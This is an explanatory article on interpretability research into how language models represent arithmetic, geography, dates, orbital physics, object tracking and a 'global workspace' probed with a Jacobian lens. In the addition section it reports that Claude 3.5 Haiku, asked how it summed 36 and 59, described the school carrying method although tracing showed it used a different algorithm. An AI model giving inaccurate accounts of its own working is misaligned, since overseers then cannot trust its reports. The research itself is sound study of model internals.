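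Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in openly available models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. They report that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks, so the ability evidently also depends on the training data or architecture.

### Addition on a clock face

Models seem to represent written numbers differently from quantities they have to count. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which are all openly available. In GPT-J, the numbers 0 to 99 were spaced almost evenly along the direction in which activity varied most. This part of the representation therefore isn't compressed like the human sense of number.

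The rest of the representation repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They model the activity for a number a as a fitted matrix multiplied by the values

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T positions. Combining a circle with a straight line gives a helix. The whole representation combines one line with four circles, all of which represent the same number.

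To add two numbers on a clock, you turn the hand by the first amount and then by the second. On the ten-position clock, 36 points to 6, which is at 216 degrees, and 59 points to 9, which is at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

| Clock | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position after both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0 | 1 | 1, so the sum is odd |
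| 5 positions | 1 | 4 | 0, so the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 positions | 6 | 9 | 5, so the sum ends in 5 |
| 100 positions | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last clock gives the full answer, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart. If noise shifted the hand by up to 10 degrees, it could point anywhere from about 92 to 98. On the ten-position clock, the numbers are 36 degrees apart, so the same noise would still leave the hand closest to 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use this method because it is more accurate. Their preliminary tests indicate that GPT-J would make many more mistakes if it relied on the straight line alone.

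To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum and replaced its activity at the first number with the activity the helix predicts for a different number. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of copying in the model's real activity for that different number. A polynomial with the same number of terms had only 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result didn't come just from fitting a flexible curve.

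In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the network. They had strong evidence for the helix before and after the addition, and much weaker evidence for exactly how the model gets from one to the other.

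The helix also doesn't explain everything these models do with numbers. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it captured less of the effect than the same number of directions chosen without assuming a shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2024 study in which Nikankin and others argue that models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, and they accept that the clock method might be one of several a model uses at once.

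All three models represented both the original numbers and the answer as helices, although the answer's helix explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of the other two models'. This is good evidence that different models can share a format for numbers. But all three are transformers trained on text in which people count in tens. The periods 2, 5 and 10 are divisors of ten, so a model trained on numbers written in base 12 would probably have periods such as 3 and 4 instead.

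The helix therefore probably reflects a human convention, as the circle for days of the week does. The models' method of addition is less likely to come from human text, because people seldom describe addition as turning a clock hand. It could have developed because it worked well in a transformer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They broke the model's activity into features and calculated which features activated which others. The model split the problem into two parallel paths.

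One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path found the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

This method doesn't need a separate step for carrying. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. In the method taught at school, you can't finish the tens column until you know whether the ones column produced a carry, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could work out the estimate and the last digit at the same time.

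The model also uses the last-digit feature outside ordinary sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature became active when a period began at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45. It was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the feature to add.

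This method clearly resembles the clock method. All the numbers that end in 9 share a position on the ten-position clock, and the estimate does a similar job to the hundred-position clock. But Anthropic's researchers describe the last-digit step as looking up a memorised answer for each pair of digits, whereas the clock method applies the same rule to every pair. The two studies used different models and tools, so we can't yet tell whether the models add differently or the researchers have described similar processes in different ways.

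When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations of it, and had separately learned to do addition through training that rewarded right answers whatever steps produced them.

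The contrast with people is smaller than it looks. People also memorise sums of single digits, and many would work out 36 + 59 in their heads by adding 60 and subtracting 1. The result applies only to sums the model answers immediately. If it writes out its working, it can carry digits between columns as people do on paper. Still, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild can represent much the same content, including the last digits and approximate size of the numbers, and reach the same answer by different algorithms. The model's explanation doesn't show which algorithm it used.

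Researchers could detect the difference from the model's mistakes, without looking inside it. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, and can only make this mistake when there is something to carry. A model whose estimate was too far off could answer either 85 or 105. It could also be wrong by ten on 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry.

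## Do models learn physics, or how people write about it?

Language models can explain addition without using the method they describe, and the same could be true of physics. Textbooks and web pages often state Newton's law of gravitation, so a model can recite it without using anything like it to predict how objects move. When Nadia's laptop slips off the desk, a model can predict "broke" from the way such stories usually go. But few stories include how long the fall takes. To predict that the laptop takes about 0.4 seconds to fall 75 centimetres, the model would need a rule such as t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

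### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the locations of places not used for fitting. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% for the release dates of songs, films and books. The probes did much worse on places within New York City (36%), many of which are obscure.

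Some of this geography might have come from the probes rather than the models. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could learn the coordinates of each country and put every place near the middle of its own. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. This error rose from 7% to 16% for left-out countries, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put these countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider only weak evidence that the models represent the map itself. For dates, there was almost no increase in error when a century was left out.

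They also intervened on a single neuron that tracked dates in the smallest model. When the prompt said that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", setting the neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted. The model therefore uses at least some of this information about dates.

A map of this kind represents where things are or when they happened, while a law of motion describes how things change. Two balls at the same height may be going up or down, so knowing their exact positions at one moment isn't enough to predict where they will be next. Gurnee and Tegmark make the same distinction, and describe their maps as ingredients of a world model that could predict causes and effects. The maps could come entirely from text, since Karkada and colleagues showed that word co-occurrences can produce a linear representation of latitude and longitude.

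### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Simulated planets make a cleaner test, because a network can learn from their positions without reading anything about physics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

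where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers a falling laptop.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were very accurate (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

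They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

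The force between a planet and a much heavier sun depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network could have worked out the remaining values from the changing distance. They also gave a simple comparison model, called an oracle, the true positions, velocities and masses. The search found Newton's law in the oracle's answers for all five samples, so the method can detect the law when the answers follow it.

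The five formulas are better read as evidence that the network's answers didn't follow any simple law than as evidence that it contained five laws. All the samples came from one fine-tuned network, and when no simple formula fits, a search may return almost anything. Like the taxi networks that gave good directions without an accurate map, this network predicted the next step very well without organising what it had learned in the way researchers expected.

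### Testing what a network guesses

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. More than one rule can always fit a few examples. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit over others. If pretraining has taught a network Newtonian mechanics, it should prefer rules that depend on the Newtonian state, which is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

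To test this, they made 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task D and recorded its answer m_D(x) for each new orbit x. In the simplest form of the test, the agreement between two orbits x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]².

Two orbits in nearly the same state should get close answers in every task and a score near zero. Orbits in very different states should usually get different answers and a score well below zero. The oracle shows how much agreement to expect for each pair. The network did badly by this standard, giving similar answers for some very different states and different answers for some very similar ones.

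A network could represent the force in a form that an ordinary probe would detect, and still not use that representation when it learns a new task from a few examples.

The test also gave poor results for Othello. Networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting legal moves requires. Pretraining still helped a great deal with new tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer pretrained on Othello correctly identified the colour with more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without pretraining. The pretrained transformer scored no better on the inductive-bias probe, so a low score doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the state.

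Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with three language models whose training data certainly covered gravity: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun, listed 450 positions and gave a number labelled "outcome" for ten of them. The number was the strength of the force, but the prompt didn't say so. The models had to predict the other 440 outcomes, with no limit on how long they could reason. Most of their answers were poor, so being able to state the law of gravity wasn't enough to recognise it in numbers that weren't identified as forces. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

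### Kepler's method or Newton's

Part of the orbit network's failure came from the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space. When they plotted a circular orbit using the network's vectors, it became four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate representation of distance, the network had little chance of calculating a force that depends on it.

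Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. Small errors then built up from step to step, sometimes sending a planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

They still didn't represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past they could use. Newton's laws say how to find a planet's next position from its last two. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

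next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet moves anticlockwise around the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the sun. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) over the next 0.2 time units. The acceleration moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network needs this correction to predict the next position from only two earlier ones, so training should strongly favour calculating something like the force.

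A network that receives 100 of a planet's positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next positions from it, as Kepler would have done. Linear probes suggest that the network did this.

| Positions the network could use | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

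The network that represented forces less accurately made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. A network that predicts better therefore doesn't always represent the underlying law better. It may instead have learned a good summary of the observed paths, even if that summary would be useless for predicting how a laptop falls.

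These experiments were also easier than the original ones, because every orbit was around a sun of the same mass and the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues probed the networks but didn't intervene on them, and their results don't show whether either network would do better when fine-tuned on a new task.

Even so, the networks never saw human writing, and their activity contained quantities that Kepler and Newton would have recognised. This is some evidence that networks and people can come to represent some of the same things independently. The evidence is limited because researchers could find only the quantities they thought to look for, and the networks might also use others that no physicist has named.

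### Springs in a prompt

A general-purpose language model can also predict motion from numbers in its prompt, without further training. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B the past positions of three weights joined in a line by two springs. The model then predicted the third weight's position over the next 32 steps, and at each step it received the true positions of the other two. Its predictions improved as the history in the prompt increased from 32 steps to 512.

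They then looked for representations of energy in the residual stream. The prompt contained only positions, so to calculate energy the model would have to infer velocities, masses and the properties of the springs. Some components of the residual stream correlated with kinetic energy (the energy of motion) and potential energy (the energy stored in the springs). The correlations were strongest in the middle layers, grew with the length of the history, and were stronger when the model's predictions succeeded.

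The evidence for total energy is weaker. Total energy stays constant within each simulated trajectory, and the main comparison used 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories, so each group had only 20 values to match. A few of the thousands of components in the residual stream could match them by chance. Song and colleagues found much lower correlations with random numbers of the same size, but that check addresses chance matches only if each random number also stayed fixed for a whole trajectory. The failed predictions were also unusual, because in most of them the model had settled on a nearly constant position.

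Song and colleagues estimated each component's contribution by multiplying its value h by the gradient ∂log p/∂h, which measures how much a small change in h would alter log p, where p is the probability of the predicted digits. They did not intervene on the energy-related components. In the middle layers, components that correlated more with energy tended to contribute more to successful predictions. This pattern did not appear for failed predictions, nor generally for the weight's position and velocity.

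This is better evidence than correlation alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model's representation of energy changed. Song and colleagues avoided steering because they think it is unclear how to find a direction for a continuous physical quantity. Changing the representation may still be possible, since Kantamneni and Tegmark changed a model's answers to sums by replacing its representation of a number. A similar experiment could replace the model's activity for a gently moving set of springs with its activity for a more energetic set, and check whether the predicted swings grow by the right amount.

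### Distant years and physical sensations

Some human-like representations of the physical world probably come from the way people write. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from the present, in either direction. Similarly, people tend to sense large numbers as closer together than small ones, a pattern psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law.

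For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the distance that best matched most models' ratings was

d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||.

With the reference year R set at 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69. Between 1615 and 1625 it is only about 0.025, so the recent decade counts for 28 times as much as the earlier one. When Li and colleagues estimated R from the ratings instead, they got 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. They also found neurons that responded more to a number labelled "Year" than to the same number labelled "Number". In several models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose on either side of it.

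Inherited similarity is a good explanation for much of this. Li and colleagues found that text encoders also cluster years in the distant past and future. People write a lot about what distinguishes 2005 from 2015, much less about what distinguishes 1615 from 1625, and hardly anything about 2415. A model could learn this clustering from text without any sense of time passing. Li and colleagues also judge human-likeness by how well the models' ratings fit a general law, which is a looser test than comparing them with people's ratings of the same years.

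Text appears to be a poorer source for what people learn through their bodies. Xu and others reported in 2025 that language models match human concepts less well on sensory and motor features than on others. We would expect this if writers leave out what readers already know from experience. A writer may say that Nadia grabbed for her falling laptop, but will seldom describe how her fingers closed or how the weight pulled at her wrist.

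Some sensory knowledge does get into text, as the match between colour words and human colour perception shows. Writers often mention colours and use them to compare things. What models can learn from text therefore seems to depend on what people choose to write down, and models that also learn from images should do better on visual features than on the feel of an action.

### Models trained on matter

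Researchers can use scientific models to look for shared representations that don't depend on people's descriptions of the world. These networks learn from data about molecules, materials or proteins, often to predict properties such as a structure's energy. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares their internal representations on two collections of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins. It reports that models with different architectures, kinds of input and training tasks represent matter in significantly similar ways, and that their representations become more alike as the models improve. It concludes that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

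This is closer to a test of independent convergence than any comparison of language models, because two networks can't have learned to represent a crystal alike from the same written descriptions of it. But scientists still decide which molecules to study and how to encode them, and much of the available data comes from quantum-mechanical calculations that share the same approximations. The models could agree partly because they have learned those choices. The comparison also relies on similarity scores, which can be high for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. And because it compares the models only with each other, it doesn't show that they represent matter as chemists do.

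The case for a universal representation is weakest for structures unlike anything in the training data, which the study tested separately. Agreement is weaker evidence there because two models can agree by failing in the same way. If each model gives nearly the same vector to every unfamiliar crystal, their representations may look alike while containing little information about the crystals. Convergence on such structures would be much stronger evidence if the models also predicted the structures' properties correctly.

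## Does a model use the same machinery for people, programs and physical things?

A language model may use one method for people, programs and physical objects, or a separate method for each. Some parts of a model are used across subjects, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit feature, which is used in sums, tables and citations. Reuse on a larger scale would mean that the same machinery tracks Nadia's beliefs, the value of a variable and the position of a key.

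### Why one mechanism could serve all three

To follow "Nadia puts the key in the box, then moves it to the drawer", a reader has to link the key to a location, replace that location when the key moves, and retrieve the latest one when asked. Following a program with the lines key = "box" and key = "drawer" requires the same three steps, as does following a story about where someone thinks the key is. Linking a name to its current value is called variable binding.

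Sharing a mechanism saves capacity. Suppose a model can infer which country a text is about from 10 kinds of clue, and uses the country to answer 16 kinds of question. Connecting each kind of clue directly to each kind of question would take 160 connections, but connecting them all through one shared representation would take only 26. Room in the residual stream is limited, so training should favour a shared representation for information that has many uses.

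The three domains also differ in ways that limit how much machinery a model can share between them. After the lines a = 5, b = a and a = 7, the variable b is still 5, because the second line copied the value once. If the key is in the box and Nadia carries the box to the garage, the key goes too. Her brother's belief about the key's location changes only if he learns that it moved. A model could therefore use one mechanism, much like the lookbacks that models use for beliefs, to store and retrieve values, locations and beliefs, and still need separate rules for updating them.

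### Does training on code help a model follow stories?

If the mechanism is shared, training on programs should help a model track objects in stories. Early evidence suggested that it does. As Drożdż and Heilbron recount, Kim and Schuster tested models in 2023 on lists of numbered boxes, their contents, and a series of moves from one box to another. Models trained only on ordinary text failed completely, even with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). GPT-3.5, which specialised in code, was the first to succeed. A 2024 follow-up with openly available models found reliable tracking in a 13-billion-parameter model after training on 500 billion extra tokens of code, while a 7-billion-parameter model needed 2 trillion extra tokens.

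But instructions about numbered boxes look more like a program than a story, so the code may have helped with the format more than with the tracking. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore wrote short stories in which a character tidies her room and moves up to four objects between containers. Each story had two continuations, one in which she later takes an object from the right place and one in which she takes it from the wrong place. A model passed if it gave the right continuation a higher probability.

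People choosing between such continuations were right 79% of the time. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 54%, barely better than guessing, at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the earlier studies had.

To track objects, the models must have used something more general than knowledge of where particular objects usually go. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words, or with absurd choices such as "skyscraper" and "justice", accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original.

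This doesn't show that code is unnecessary, because both model families studied in detail had some code in their training data. The models also had an easier task with the stories. They had to say where an object ended up, and in the published examples the answer is always the container named in its last move. In the earlier studies, models had to say what a box contained, which can require combining several moves in and out of it. This may explain some of the difference between the results.

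People and models may also solve the task differently. Human accuracy on these continuations fell from 89% to 76% as the stories became more complex, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect. The difference may be because only the people had to rely on memory.

Transformers can track changes by a method that few people would choose. Drożdż and Heilbron cite a 2025 study by Li, Guo and Andreas of transformers trained to combine permutations, which are reorderings like the shuffles in a game with three cups and a ball. The networks used associative scans, which combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so eight shuffles take three rounds instead of eight steps. The same method would work for cups, for variables that swap values or for people who change seats. It is unclear whether language models use it when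 they read ordinary stories.

### A shared format in the middle layers

The semantic hub hypothesis extends the idea of reuse from tracking to meaning in general. Under this hypothesis, a model converts different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese, code and images, into a shared format in its middle layers, then converts the result into the output the task requires. If so, editing a representation associated with one kind of data should change the model's output in another.

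Anthropic's researchers made such an edit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They asked a Claude model, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Its middle layers contained representations of the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long". This would be hard to explain if the model processed the two languages entirely separately.

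In the paper, Anthropic's researchers also make the broader claim that language models have developed something with a similar function to the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for report, reasoning and control, when it enters a workspace that all of these systems can read. The researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything.

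### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put their accessible thoughts into words, so the researchers looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

An older tool, the logit lens, decodes the activity h at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. It multiplies h by the matrix W, which normally turns the last layer's activity into a score for every token. This works poorly in early layers because the model represents information differently there than in the last layer.

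The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. For a given layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity at token t would affect the final activity at t and every later token t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Applying the lens to an activity h then gives

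softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that this activity would, on average, dispose the model to say.

The averaging matters because a representation's effects can depend on context. In a question about how many legs a spider has, activity for "spider" makes the answer "eight" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't, but it still tends to make the model more likely to mention spiders. Averaging keeps this general tendency and removes most of the effects specific to one question.

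The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. These directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activity. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activity that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in non-negative amounts. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Its contents make sense only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token.

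Within those layers, the lens picks up content from very different inputs. It showed a model recognising a face in an image. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the lens displayed "ERROR" when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. When Claude read the letters of a protein sequence, the lens displayed the protein's biological function. A shared format would produce this range, but readouts alone don't show that the model uses the information.

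### Report, control, reasoning and reuse

The researchers tested whether the J-space affects what a model reports by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model said it had thought of rugby.

This alone doesn't show that the J-space is special, because changing any representation of the sport might have the same effect. The researchers found a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the model's activity when they asked it to talk about that concept. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. They also did this for hidden steps in reasoning, using vectors from prompts that implied the same step in different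 ways.

| What the swap was meant to change | J-lens directions | J-space part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model names (new item among its top five answers) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| The answer to a two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Even the 28% was mostly indirect, because the larger part of each vector worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. When the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed, the figure fell to 6%.

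One reasoning experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, random swaps of the hidden step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

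Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained something of "eight", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The evidence for control is weaker. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruit or working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the lens showed "orange" in the first case, and "nine" followed by "seven" in the second. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. However, just mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. In another test with 40 concepts, the concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, even when the model was told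 not to think about it. Instructions therefore affect the J-space, but much of the effect may come from their mention of the concept.

The test of flexible reuse bears most directly on shared machinery. The researchers gave the model prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They made the same swap from France to China in each, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit would probably have changed only one answer.

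They extended this test to countries, months, animals and number words, asking four kinds of question about each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. One representation can therefore serve several operations, but even at double strength the swap failed in almost half the trials.

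### What the model does without the J-space

The researchers tested whether all processing goes through the J-space by changing its contents and checking which tasks were disrupted. They used eight passages, each in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

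The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. This representation affected the answer only when the model had to name the language or use it to answer another question. The model evidently uses at least one other representation of the language when it writes.

The character counts that help Claude decide where to break a line show a similar split. When the model simply continued a passage with lines of fixed width, no counts appeared in the J-space, and an edit to replace any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the count did appear, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the edit changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model can apparently bring information into the J-space when a question requires it.

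The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except any that matched words the model was about to say. With the strongest version of this intervention, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it still classified sentiment and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

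The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The division isn't clean, though, because removing the directions also badly hurt the model's performance on trivia questions, many of which seem to need little more than recalling a fact. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

### Comparison with the brain's workspace

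In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, find that the J-space matches the brain's workspace in several ways. The model can report the J-space's contents, many different operations can use them, and much routine processing goes on without them. The J-space also has limited capacity and unusually strong connections to the rest of the network.

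The evidence for strong connections comes from the model's weights. Each layer has an MLP block, which does the computing within each token position. In the middle layers, the next layer's MLP block amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads also seemed to specialise in carrying J-space contents from one token to another. In one test, the researchers added a concept to the model's activity and asked the model what it had detected. Switching off these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads had no such effect.

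The J-space may be closer in capacity to human working memory than the 25 or so J-lens directions active at once suggest, because several directions can represent one idea. Dehaene and Naccache put human capacity at three or four items. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time across the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list contained only animals, the J-space soon filled with animal words, including some that hadn't appeared yet. A single colour word then displaced most of them.

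The human workspace also shows ignition, a sudden jump in brain activity to a strong, widespread state when a faint stimulus becomes conscious. To look for something similar, the researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' vectors. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache find this encouraging but think ignition hasn't been fully demonstrated. It also isn't clear that contents compete for space in the model as they do in people.

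| | Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Directions in units that also do other work |
| How contents last | Loops of activity between brain regions | No loops within a pass, though the model can write words and read them back |
| Access to the recent past | Limited and quickly lost | Attention can return to any earlier token |
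| Kinds of content | Words, images, movements and more | Mostly concepts that a single token can name |

Claude also has no body, and it has no lasting memory of particular events because a conversation doesn't change its weights. Dehaene and Naccache expect the lack of both to make its representation of itself very different from a person's. They don't think the differences in anatomy rule out conscious processing in machines.

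Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with the Anthropic team, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments. In one, the model read about croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, it named France about five times as often. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing an automatic response.

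The workspace paper also suggests that a workspace may be a general solution that brains and artificial systems both arrive at when they need to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results. The J-space was present before post-training, and nobody built it into the architecture, which is consistent with independent convergence. Human writing could still have shaped it, because people often write out their reasoning. The paper predicts that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Finding one would suggest that the workspace's format depends on what the model has to produce.

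### Tests on open models

Most of the experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which is openly available. It also offers preliminary evidence of more abstract contents. When the model read ambiguous sentences, Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" became active and seemed to affect how it processed them. The review focuses on the claim that models store intermediate results in such a space, which could be true even if the space doesn't resemble the brain's global workspace.

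Smaller tests have checked only whether the lens produces sensible words. *J-Space* (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens displayed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, an online tool built in partnership with Anthropic, also displays "spiders" for a Qwen model. Neither example shows that the model uses the word to find the answer.

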